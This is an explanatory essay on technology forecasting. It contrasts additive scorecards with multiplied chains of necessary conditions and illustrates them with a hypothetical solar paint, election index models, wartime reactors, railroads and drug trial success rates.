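# Additive Scorecards and Conjunctive Chains in Forecasting Transformative Technology

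## Adding factors and multiplying conditions

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict whether and when a technology will arrive, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recounts that it became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. Forecasters have since used expert panels, trend lines, computer models and written scenarios. With any of these methods, forecasters who break a question into parts must then combine the parts into one answer, and there are two common ways to do it.

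In an additive scorecard, the forecaster scores several factors that favor the outcome and adds the scores, sometimes giving some factors more weight than others. In a conjunctive chain, the forecaster lists conditions that must all hold, estimates the probability of each given that the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the probabilities.

### Six numbers and two answers

Solar paint is an imaginary product that turns the sunlight on a wall into electricity. A forecaster wants to know whether a million houses will have it by 2040 and writes down six numbers between 0 and 1.

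| Input | Number |
|---|---|
| The pigment gives a useful current in the laboratory | 0.9 |
| A factory can make the paint by the ton | 0.9 |
| The coating survives ten years of weather | 0.1 |
| Safety regulators approve it | 0.9 |
| It costs less than rooftop panels | 0.9 |
| Builders are willing to apply it | 0.9 |

The six numbers add up to 4.6, so their average is 0.77. Their product is 0.06, because the five high numbers multiply to 0.59 and the weather factor multiplies that by 0.1. The difference is even clearer in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 0.77 corresponds to odds of about 3.3 to 1 in favor, and 0.06 to about 16 to 1 against. Treating both figures as probabilities would therefore give two forecasts from the same six inputs, with odds that differ by a factor of more than fifty.

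The difference comes from compensation: in a sum, a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. Caperna (2023), in *Aggregation methods*, a set of course slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the arithmetic mean as perfectly substitutable, meaning that an equal surplus in one component offsets a shortfall in another. If the paint washes off in the first rain, the weather input drops from 0.1 to 0, which lowers the average only from 0.77 to 0.75 but reduces the product to zero. Caperna offers the geometric mean as a less compensatory choice. For six numbers, it is the sixth root of their product, or 0.62 with the original weather input of 0.1. This is much closer to the average than to the product because taking the root brings the figure back to the size of a typical input.

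### Why the average is not yet a probability

The average of 0.77 is not calculated from how often products like solar paint succeed. It also depends on how many factors are on the list. If the forecaster adds a seventh factor, such as whether homeowners like the colors, and scores it 0.9, the average rises to 0.79, even though the paint still peels just as fast.

To convert a score into a probability, a forecaster needs a record of past outcomes. The forecaster could score a few hundred earlier inventions on the same card and find what percentage of those scoring near 0.77 reached the market. If 30 percent did, a score of 0.77 corresponds to a probability of about 0.3. This conversion calibrates the score, which means it matches stated probabilities to how often such events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of them happen.

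There is a worse problem if the six inputs are probabilities and the paint can succeed only if all six conditions hold. A 0.77 probability of success is then impossible. Solar paint cannot be more likely to succeed than to survive the weather, so its probability of success is at most 0.1, whatever the other five numbers are.

### When the product is a probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The usual notation for the probability of B on the assumption of A is P(B given A). The rule for multiplying a series of conditions, the chain rule, uses conditional probabilities at every step after the first:

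P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Tsun's *Probability & Statistics with Applications to Computing* introduces the rule with a deck of cards. The chance of drawing the ace of spades, then the ten of clubs, then the four of diamonds is 1/52 × 1/51 × 1/50, because each draw leaves one card fewer. The conditions can come in any order, but each probability must assume that all the earlier conditions hold. Multiplying the plain probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), is correct in general only if the events are independent, meaning that learning some of them have happened does not change the probability of the others.

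The correction is tiny with cards but much larger in another of Tsun's examples. Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it three times. One coin lands heads with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.9, so each toss taken alone has a 0.6 probability of heads. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.22 for three heads in a row, but the correct figure is 0.38. A head on the first toss is evidence that the coin is the 0.9 one, which raises the probability of a second head to 0.75, and two heads raise the probability of a third to 0.84. The choice of coin is a common cause, a fact that raises or lowers the probability of several stages together. The multiple-stage fallacy is making an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying their probabilities. Critics who accuse a forecaster of it partly mean that the forecaster has neglected common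 causes.

Whether 0.06 is right for solar paint depends on what the forecaster meant by the six numbers. If each is the probability of a condition given that all those above it in the table hold, then 0.06 is the probability that all six hold. If each is the probability of a condition without assuming anything about the others, the six numbers only place the probability that all six hold between 0 and 0.1. It would be near 0.1 if a coating that lasts would almost certainly also attract a factory, satisfy regulators and win over builders. It would be lower if only an expensive resin could make the coating last, because the paint would then be less likely to undercut rooftop panels. If the probability that it undercuts them, given that it survives the weather, is 0.2 instead of 0.9, the product falls to about 0.01.

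A forecaster can multiply the probabilities correctly and still get the wrong forecast if the list of conditions is incomplete. In *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (1997), the philosopher Norman Swartz discusses five conditions that a textbook author claimed were together enough for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player. Swartz's students quickly found more: the listener must not be deaf, the tape must not be at its end, and the listener must not die between pressing the button and hearing the music. Swartz sees no practical limit to such additions. Most are so likely to hold that leaving them out barely changes the product, but leaving out an unlikely one makes the product too high.

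### Could it happen without?

The opposite mistake is to put a merely favorable factor into the chain, which makes the product too low. A favorable factor makes the outcome more likely, but the outcome could happen without it. The chain should contain only necessary conditions, or stages, without which the outcome cannot happen.

A forecaster can easily list a condition as necessary when it isn't. Good batteries were on the Walkman list, but Swartz points out in a note that they are not strictly necessary, since the machine needs some source of power and can also run from a wall socket. The weather input for solar paint has the same problem. If the paint were cheap enough, people could put on a fresh coat every third year. The necessary condition is then broader, something like "the paint pays for itself before it wears off". The forecaster might give that 0.4. With the other five numbers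 unchanged, this rewording quadruples the forecast from 0.06 to 0.24.

Often the outcome can come about by several routes. Swartz's example is a trip from Calgary to Vancouver, which a traveler can make by air, rail, car, bicycle or horse. Buying a plane ticket is necessary for flying there as a regular passenger but not for getting there. When there is more than one route, the forecaster has to build a chain for each and then combine them. Tsun does this for a small network in which a message can travel from A to D through either B or C. If every link works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a single path works with probability 0.81. The probability that at least one of the two works is 0.81 + 0.81 − 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.96. The subtraction is needed because the sum double-counts the cases in which both paths work.

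### Flight, reactors and railroads

The test is easier to judge on technologies that already exist. The Wright brothers flew with a gasoline engine, and a forecaster in 1890 could well have listed a good gasoline engine as a condition for powered flight, but flight was possible without one. In 1933 the brothers William and George Besler put a steam engine into an ordinary Travel Air biplane and made a number of successful flights at Oakland, California, according to Scientific American's *A Steam Driven Airplane* (1933). The airplane flew even though it was 300 pounds overweight because the engine came from an old automobile. Flying's *A Steam-Powered Airplane, Anyone?* gives the engine's output as 150 horsepower and its weight as about 500 pounds. The same article describes a steam monoplane of 1874 that took off downhill and continued to descend. Powered flight needed an engine with enough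 power for its weight. Gasoline was a very strong favorable factor because it made such an engine much easier to build.

Early nuclear reactors are a harder case. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split other atoms. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons. *Heavy Water Reactors* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) lists heavy water, graphite and beryllium as the practical options. A moderator is therefore a necessary condition for such a reactor, but it doesn't have to be heavy water. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago proved this on December 2, 1942, when their pile of uranium and purified graphite sustained a chain reaction. German physicists, who had given up on graphite, depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that Allied bombers and commandos kept attacking, and never got a reactor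 to work.

Whether an outcome could happen without a given condition depends on how the outcome is defined and what the forecaster holds fixed. The German wartime reactor program, which treated heavy water as necessary, is an example. The usual account attributes this to an error. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programs, traces the decision to an experiment of January 1941 in which Walther Bothe found that neutrons traveled about 35 centimeters through graphite, when the correct value was about 50. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject much of this story. They recalculated the wartime measurements and found that Bothe's graphite was in fact unsuitable. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, against 1.4 for the best American grade. The Americans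 owed their advantage mainly to a very pure petroleum coke, and German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. If Park and colleagues are right, heavy water was unnecessary for a reactor in general but, with the supply of coke held fixed, close to necessary for a German reactor during the war.

Economic historians still disagree about how much railroads mattered to American economic growth. According to the economists Donaldson and Hornbeck, early historians often presumed that the growth of the nineteenth century could not have happened without them. Robert Fogel tested this in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) by estimating what the country would have looked like with only canals, rivers and wagons. He concluded, according to a review essay by Lance Davis, that without railroads Americans would have reached the income per person of January 1, 1890 three months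 later, by March 31. Such a short delay suggests that railroads were not indispensable.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, estimate a much larger loss from removing the railroads than Fogel did. Fogel counted what it would have cost to move the same goods by other means, which is the whole loss only if factories were already using the efficient amount of labor, capital and materials. Hornbeck and Rotemberg infer from census data that factories were using too little, so every expansion added more to output than it cost, and cheap rail transport caused a great deal of expansion. They estimate that without railroads national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower, on top of Fogel's 2.7 percent. Assuming that fewer immigrants would also have come, the loss is 27 percent. More canals would have made up only a small share of the loss.

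Even 27 percent is far less than the century's total growth. Railroads look like a favorable factor on either account if the outcome is "the United States becomes an industrial country". If the outcome is "the United States is about as rich in 1890 as it actually was", they are dispensable by Fogel's figures and close to necessary by Hornbeck and Rotemberg's. A forecaster cannot apply the test without first saying how much growth counts.

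### The choice of method in AI forecasting

Forecasts about AI also depend on how the outcome is defined. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, but individual forecasters define it more narrowly, each in their own way. Capable robots are a necessary condition for machines to do all human work, but only a favorable factor for machines to do all office work. Two people may agree about chips, robots and research and still publish very different probabilities, because one added and the other multiplied, or because they drew up their lists for different outcomes. A reader who sees only the final figures will take this for a disagreement about AI. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drew up, commit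 to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to justify it and state their assumptions. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that they also have to specify the pathways by which a model could do serious harm and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. Whether a company treats its warning signs as factors or as conditions can change the risk it reports by as much as the same choice changed the forecast for solar paint.

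## When a sum of favorable factors forecasts well

To make a scorecard, a forecaster chooses the factors, scores each one, decides how much each should count and turns the total into a forecast. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) works through an example from graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The factors were the applicant's score on a standard admissions test, their average grade in college and the college's selectivity.

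Scores on different scales need to be standardized before they are added. Dawes compares an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers puts the first applicant far ahead, but only because test scores run to 800 and grades to 4. Standardizing each factor means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely applicants spread around the average. If the standard deviations were 75 points for the test and 0.25 for grades, the first applicant would lead by 0.9 standard deviations on the test and trail by 1.6 on grades, so the second would come out ahead.

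Regression can find the weights that best fit past cases. With too few past cases, a forecaster can guess the weights or make them all equal. The forecaster also uses past cases to turn the total into a forecast. For a quantity such as a share of the vote, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Conditions Under Which Index Models Are Useful*, recommend fitting a straight line through past totals and past results. For a yes-or-no outcome, the forecaster can count how many past cases with a similar total succeeded, as with the earlier inventions in the solar paint example. More cases give a more precise estimate of the success rate. If 90 out of 300 similar inventions succeeded, the true rate is probably between 25 and 35 percent. If 3 out of 10 did, it could plausibly be between 7 and 65 percent.

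A new technology may have no past cases, so the forecaster doesn't know how often such technologies succeed or how much an extra point on the scorecard improves the chances. Older technologies can substitute for the missing cases only if the factors affected them the same way they will affect the new one. Scores for general AI have this problem. Dawes discusses a similar case, in which an admissions committee wants to predict "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define well and which would take at least 20 years to observe. Dawes argues for adding up the factors anyway, because the committee knows whether each one raises or lowers the chances of success. The totals rank the applicants, which is enough to fill a fixed number of places, but a forecaster can't use a ranking alone to judge whether one particular technology will arrive by 2040.

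### When adding is exactly right

Adding is exactly right if the factors are independent pieces of evidence and the forecaster adds them as log-odds, the logarithms of odds. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If H is the outcome and E a piece of evidence, then

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

The same formula holds for "not H". Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and leaves

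odds of H given E = odds of H × P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It equals 3 if the evidence turns up three times as often when H happens as when it doesn't. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again by its own ratio, provided that the two pieces are independent both among the cases where H happens and among those where it doesn't. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms,

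new log-odds = old log-odds + log(ratio 1) + log(ratio 2) + ...

Suppose that one invention in ten reaches the market, so the odds before any evidence are 1:9. Solar paint has had a successful field trial, a licensing deal and a large advance order. Each of these occurs for 60 percent of the inventions that succeed and 20 percent of those that fail, so each triples the odds. The numbers for 10,000 inventions are as follows.

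| Good news so far | Successes | Failures | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1:9 | 10% |
| Field trial | 600 | 1,800 | 1:3 | 25% |
| Field trial and license | 360 | 360 | 1:1 | 50% |
| All three | 216 | 72 | 3:1 | 75% |

Because 9 is 3 × 3, we can count the odds in triplings. The paint starts two triplings below even odds and the evidence adds three, which puts it one tripling above even odds, or 75 percent.

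Now suppose the good news is three newspaper reports of the same field trial. Once the first report is out, the other two will follow whether or not the paint succeeds, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they add nothing. The correct probability is 25 percent, but a forecaster who gives each report a full point still gets 75 percent. Most real evidence is partly redundant. If the trial prompted the licensing deal and the deal prompted the order, the deal and the order might each multiply the odds by only 1.5, which gives 43 percent.

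By the same arithmetic, a factor with a likelihood ratio of 9 should get twice as many points as one with a ratio of 3. The absence of a factor also changes the odds. In the example, 40 percent of successes and 80 percent of failures lack a successful field trial, so learning that there wasn't one halves the odds of success.

In this kind of sum, favorable evidence can legitimately outweigh unfavorable evidence, unless some of the evidence rules the outcome out. Such evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which no number of points can offset. An ordinary scorecard, on which the lowest score is 0 out of 10, cannot record that a necessary condition has failed.

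### Why equal weights do so well

Forecasters rarely know the likelihood ratios, but Dawes collected evidence that crude weights usually don't ruin a scorecard. The table gives correlations between predictions and results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The fitted weights come from regression and were tested on cases not used to set them.

| What people predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
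|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades at Illinois (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

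Even the random weights had the correct sign, so a better grade never counted against an applicant. Equal weights beat the average judge in all five studies and beat fitted weights in three of the four for which Dawes reports both. These results are a little less impressive than they look because both Illinois rows concern the same 90 students. Also, the judges in the faculty ratings row were Oregon's admissions committee, and their figure covers only 23 of the 111 students.

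According to Dawes, fitted weights need about 15 or 20 cases per factor before they do better than equal ones. The exception, the psychiatric study, had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score, and fitted weights did much better there. The Illinois study had 9 students per factor. With so few cases, chance variation in the sample produces differences in the regression weights that don't reflect real differences in importance. Equal weights avoid this error, and they lose little accuracy because moderate changes in the weights barely alter the ranking. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

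Human judgment remains essential for choosing the factors, even when a formula combines them better than people do. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw and rated the overall severity of each case. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did.

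Graefe and Armstrong build on these findings with what they call the index method, in which the forecaster lists all the factors that matter, scores each by the direction in which it points, and adds the scores with equal weights. They recommend it when there are many factors, few past cases, and known directions for each factor's effect. They leave out factors whose direction is disputed by contradictory evidence. For regression, they require 100 cases per factor, more than Dawes did. The index method's advantage over regression can be slight. In a comparison they cite, covering 20 problems from psychology, economics, biology and other fields, regression was correct on 77 percent of choices in the cases used to fit it, and equal weights on 73 percent. On new cases, regression was correct on 68 percent and equal weights on 69 percent.

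They also say the index method does poorly when one factor outweighs all the others combined. In that case, they would forecast from that factor alone. The weather input for solar paint is one such factor.

### Forecasting election results

Presidential elections suit the index method because there are few of them and many things can influence the result. Graefe (2015), in *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, tested nine published regression models of the US vote on the ten elections from 1976 to 2012. Replacing the fitted weights with equal ones improved six of the nine models and lowered the error by 5 percent on average. Graefe then combined all 27 variables from the nine models in one equal-weights model. It missed the vote share by an average of 1.3 percentage points, an error 48 percent lower than the typical regression model's and 29 percent lower than the best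 one's.

Most of the improvement therefore came from using more information. Equal weights made this possible, because regression cannot determine 27 weights from fewer than 27 elections. The 1.3-point result is probably better than a forecaster could have achieved at the time, because the people who chose the variables already knew many of the results. The original models had the same advantage, however, so comparing them with the equal-weight model is reasonably fair.

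Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Do econometric models provide more accurate forecasts when they are more conservative*, extended the test to 18 models from nine countries. A typical model had 16 elections and three variables. Equal weights reduced the median error by 10 percent and improved 15 of the 18 models, but they raised the error of a Portuguese model by 82 percent. Pooling all the variables was possible only for the United States and Australia, where it cut the typical error by 43 percent and 10 percent respectively. The reported average of 26 percent thus combines two very different results. The US figure also doesn't independently confirm the earlier 48 percent, since it comes from many of the same elections. Averaging the forecasts of the eight US models cut the error by 36 percent, so a forecaster can get most of the benefit without a scorecard.

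### The Keys to the White House

The best-known election scorecard is the Keys to the White House, which the historian Allan Lichtman and the geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok developed in 1981. It consists of 13 true-or-false statements, such as "The economy is not in recession during the election campaign." True answers favor the party that holds the White House. If six or more statements are false, Lichtman predicts that the party will lose.

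Lichtman has used the Keys to forecast every election since 1984, and many news outlets have called the record perfect. PollyVote's *Keys to the White House* reports nine correct calls out of ten through 2020. The miss was in 2000, when Lichtman picked Al Gore, who won the popular vote but not the presidency. Lichtman defended that call by saying that the Keys predict the popular vote. In 2016, however, he picked Donald Trump, who won the presidency but lost the popular vote by about two points.

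The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* (2024) argues against counting both as successes. The article, whose writers build election models themselves, quotes an October 2016 paper in which Lichtman still wrote that the Keys predict the popular vote, not the Electoral College. PBS also reported at the time that Lichtman had expected Trump to win both the popular vote and the Electoral College. In 2020, Lichtman wrote that he had switched in 2016 to predicting the Electoral College winner because the two tallies had diverged so much in recent years. The Postrider found no evidence from before the election that he had switched.

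In September 2024 Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win. According to American University's *Harris or Trump* (2024), eight keys were true, three were false and two foreign policy keys could still change. Six false keys predict defeat, so the forecast would have held even if both had gone against Harris. She lost both the Electoral College and the popular vote. Lichtman has been right in nine of eleven elections if every forecast is judged by the popular vote, and also if every forecast is judged by the Electoral College. The count reaches ten only if 2000 is judged by the popular vote and 2016 by the Electoral College.

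Lichtman blamed misinformation for his incorrect 2024 forecast, telling FOX 5 DC that the system depends on "a rational, pragmatic electorate". If so, a rational electorate is a necessary condition for the scorecard to work, but none of its keys covers that condition.

Nine correct calls out of eleven is also weak evidence of skill. PollyVote quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues, who point out that landslides are easy to call and that calling a near-tie is little better than tossing a coin. Picking the poll leader would have been right in nine of the ten elections from 1984 to 2020, though Lichtman often made his call much earlier. Forecasting vote shares is a stricter test. In *Index Methods for Forecasting*, Armstrong and Cuzán (2006) used the number of true keys to forecast the incumbent party's share and found that this performed well compared with regression models. PollyVote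 puts the average error at roughly two points, which is respectable for a simple count and better evidence for the Keys than the list of winners.

Some of the keys leave room for judgment after the fact. Lichtman gave Barack Obama the key for charisma in 2008 but not in 2012. Before the 2016 election, he counted the third-party key against the Democrats, and American University's *Presidential Predictions* warned that the forecast could change if the Libertarian candidate, Gary Johnson, fell below 5 percent. Johnson did fall below 5 percent, but the total against the Democrats stayed at six. The Postrider points out that Lichtman had left another key open, on whether Hillary Clinton had faced a serious contest for the nomination, and that it counted against the Democrats once the result was in.

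Choosing the factors after the fact is a bigger danger than scoring them after the fact. Lichtman and Keilis-Borok picked the original keys by studying the 31 elections from 1860 to 1980, so the close fit to those elections is not a test of the Keys. A yes-or-no factor unrelated to elections has about a 3.5 percent chance of matching at least 21 of 31 results. Someone who tried 200 such factors would find about seven that did, and could combine them into a scorecard that fits past elections well but is useless for predicting the next one. Lichtman replies that he started from the theory that voters judge how well the party in power has governed, and did not find the Keys by searching through data. That reduces the danger, but only forecasts made in advance can show by how much.

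### Scoring early technology projects

Companies use scorecards to decide which research projects to fund when it is too early for a business plan. *Scoring methods for evaluating and selecting early stage technology and innovation projects* (Mitchell, Phaal and Athanassopoulou, 2018) gives an example based on a scorecard that DuPont used. Each project scores 10, 3 or 1 on each of seven factors, including competitive advantage and market attractiveness.

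Their main objection to a single list is that high scores on some factors can make up for low scores on others. An uninteresting opportunity does not become interesting because it is easy, and a huge market is no use to a company that lacks the skills to serve it. They therefore score opportunity and feasibility separately, with about five to seven factors each, and multiply the two averages. On their scale from 0 to 8, a middling project scores 4 on both, and its product of 16 marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable. A project that scores 8 for opportunity and 1 for feasibility has an average of 4.5, slightly better than middling, but its product is 8, well below the line.

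Within each list, high scores can still hide a fatal weakness. A project that scores 6 on six feasibility factors and 0 on the seventh averages 5.1, well above the midpoint. Mitchell and colleagues therefore set "show stopper" thresholds on particular factors, and the company rejects any project that scores below one, whatever its total. Each threshold adds a necessary condition to the scorecard.

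Much of their other advice fits the log-odds arithmetic. No two factors should measure the same thing, because it would then be counted twice. A score of 5 should be an equally good sign of success on every factor, so that every point has the same value and the factors need no separate weights. They therefore attach a concrete description to each score. For market growth, 0 means a stagnant market and 8 means more than 50 percent a year. They also ask each participant to record a best and a worst plausible score before the group meets, so that the first or loudest speaker doesn't sway the rest.

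Mitchell and colleagues report no test of whether high-scoring projects succeeded more often than low-scoring ones. Their dividing line of 16 is the midpoint of the scale and isn't based on a success rate, so a project that scores 20 has no known probability of success. The good results for equal weights come from students, patients and voters, and we don't know whether they carry over to inventions. A company could find out by keeping its scores and comparing them with what happened, but it would learn mostly about the projects it funded, because the ones it turned down seldom go ahead.

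## When a product of necessary conditions forecasts well

Unlike a scorecard total, the product of a chain is already a probability, but it is the probability that all the stages hold, and the forecaster wants the probability of the outcome. This formula connects the two:

P(outcome) = P(all stages hold) × P(outcome given that all hold) + P(outcome happens although some stage fails)

A chain is valid if its product equals the left-hand side, which requires three conditions. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier stages, as in the chain rule. Every stage must be necessary for the outcome, so that the last term is zero. The final stage must amount to the outcome, so that the outcome is certain once every stage holds.

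The chain for solar paint doesn't meet the last requirement. All six conditions could hold and the paint could go on sale in 2037, but a million houses might still not have it by 2040 because few people repaint their house in any given year. The forecaster can fix this by adding a seventh stage, "given all of the above, a million houses have the paint by 2040". If its probability is 0.5, the forecast falls from 0.06 to 0.03. Without such a stage, a chain of necessary conditions gives only an upper bound. The stage also covers any conditions the forecaster forgot to list, like the ones Swartz's students kept finding for the Walkman.

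A chain that covers only one route to an outcome gives a lower bound on the outcome's probability. If homeowners could apply the paint themselves, it might succeed even if every builder refused it, so its total probability of success is at least the probability of success through builders. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a chain of this kind. It assigns probabilities to the premises of an argument that AI systems will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. It covers only this route and allows that AI could cause such a catastrophe in other ways. If its probabilities are right, their product is a lower bound on the total risk from AI, but if they are too high, the product may exceed the total risk.

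### How small errors compound

If a technology must complete six stages, each with a true probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the probability that it completes all six is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 percent. A forecaster who estimates each stage at 0.8 gets 26 percent, about half the correct figure. On a scorecard, the same six errors would only lower the average from 0.9 to 0.8.

Such errors are hard to notice. A forecaster who expects eight successes out of ten won't be surprised by nine. It would take dozens of similar forecasts to show that the true probability was 0.9 rather than 0.8, and a forecaster seldom has dozens for one stage of a new technology.

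Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of the six estimates is equally likely to be about 12 percent too high or too low, independently of the others, the product is typically off by about 30 percent. It is off by a factor of two only if all six errors are in the same direction, which is unlikely by chance but can easily happen if the forecaster is generally pessimistic about the technology.

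An error of 0.1 also matters more in an unlikely stage than in a likely one. Raising the weather input for solar paint from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the forecast, while lowering another input from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces it by only 11 percent. The forecaster should therefore spend most of the research time on the weather.

### When the stages are uncertain

A forecaster may not know the probability of a stage, only a range of possible values. Take two stages of the solar paint project: the coating survives the weather, and regulators find that it doesn't leak toxic chemicals. Each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, and the forecaster thinks the two values equally likely. If the stages are unrelated, the four combinations of values are equally likely. If both stages depend on whether the pigment is chemically stable, only two combinations are possible.

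| Probability of first stage | Probability of second stage | Product | Chance of this case if independent | Chance of this case with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 25% | 50% |

With independence, the mean of the products is 0.25 and the median is 0.09. The forecaster should report the mean, because across many such projects both stages would hold 25 percent of the time. The median is much lower because the product of 0.81 raises only the mean. A forecaster who runs a simulation and reports the median would give about a third of the correct probability.

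The common cause raises the mean to 0.41. Correct conditioning gives the same answer, because success at the first stage is evidence about the pigment, just as a first head was evidence about Tsun's coin. That success raises the probability of a stable pigment from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of success at the second stage to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.82 gives 0.41. The difference grows with the number of stages. With six such stages, the probability that all hold is 1.6 percent if they are independent and 27 percent if they share one common cause.

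The same effect arises when engineers estimate the probability that several safety devices will fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out in its guidance on uncertainty that estimates for similar components often come from the same data, so if one estimate is wrong, the others are wrong in the same way. Ignoring this makes the calculated average risk too low. Suppose two identical pumps share a failure probability that is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. Squaring the average, 0.01, gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. But because both pumps have the same true failure rate, the correct figure is the average of the two squared probabilities, which is about 1.8 in 10,000.

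For some questions the mean isn't enough. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) discuss why we see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. In their simplified example, the probability that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and its chance of being empty would be less than 1 in 10⁴³. When they instead repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty in 21 percent of the draws.

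The average number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations, but in the second, a few draws produce very large numbers and half produce fewer than about nine. Sandberg and colleagues find the same skew when they combine values from published estimates of the real factors. Their mean is 53 million detectable civilizations in our galaxy and their median is 100, with a 30 percent chance that the expected number is below one.

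The spread matters here because the same unknown factors apply to every star. It would also matter when forecasting whether at least one of a hundred companies will succeed with the same unproven chemistry. For a single attempt, only the mean matters, because it is the probability of success.

### Adding dates to the chain

Technology forecasts usually have a deadline, and the chance of meeting it depends on how the timing of the conditions is related. If three conditions are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of coming true by 2040, the chance that all three do is 12.5 percent. If they arrive together, perhaps because one breakthrough brings about all three, the chance is 50 percent.

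The probability is even lower if work on each condition can start only after the previous one is met. The table assumes that the forecast starts in 2026 and that a condition that hasn't yet been met has the same chance of being met every year. In the last row, each condition has a 50 percent chance of being met within 14 years of the start of work on it.

| How the three conditions relate | Chance that all hold by 2040 | Year in which the chance reaches 50% |
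|---|---|---|
| They arrive together | 50% | 2040 |
| Separate work in parallel | 12.5% | about 2058 |
| One after another | 3% | about 2080 |

Conditions that people work on in parallel are all met when the slowest one is. For three independent conditions to have a 50 percent chance of all being met, each needs a 79 percent chance. Conditions met in sequence add their durations, so a forecaster can't multiply three probabilities of completion "by 2040" as if all the work started today. A factory that has to wait for the pigment is much more likely to be ready by 2040 if the pigment arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2039.

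Planners of large projects call the parallel case merge bias. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, recommends checking schedules for it. In an example from GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, an electrical test and a plumbing test each have a 60 percent chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36 percent, and with a third such test, the chance that all three do is 22 percent.

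GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship's schedule in which 57 lines of work led into one delivery milestone. If each had a 99 percent chance of being on time, independently of the others, the milestone would have a 56 percent chance of being on time. The program's managers had not analyzed this risk, and the milestone was already five days behind.

### Success rates in drug development

Drug development is a good place to test chains because thousands of drugs have gone through the same stages. Phase 1 trials test whether a drug is safe, Phase 2 trials test whether it works against a particular disease, and Phase 3 trials test whether it works in larger groups of patients and how it compares with other treatments. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) used records of trials from 2000 to 2015 covering more than 21,000 compounds. They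 calculated the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 would win approval for a particular disease in two ways.

The usual phase-by-phase method finds the success rate of each phase separately and multiplies the rates. The path-by-path method follows each drug from the start and calculates the share that were eventually approved. For drugs from industry, the first method gave an approval rate of 6.9 percent and the second gave 13.8 percent.

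This difference comes from gaps in the trial sequence, not from the multiplication. With complete records, multiplying the three rates cancels the number of drugs entering Phase 2 and the number entering Phase 3, which leaves approvals divided by starts. Wong and colleagues confirm that the two methods should agree when no records are missing. But some drugs in the database have a Phase 1 trial and a Phase 3 trial with no Phase 2 trial. Either the record is missing or the company skipped the phase, as Biogen did with its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

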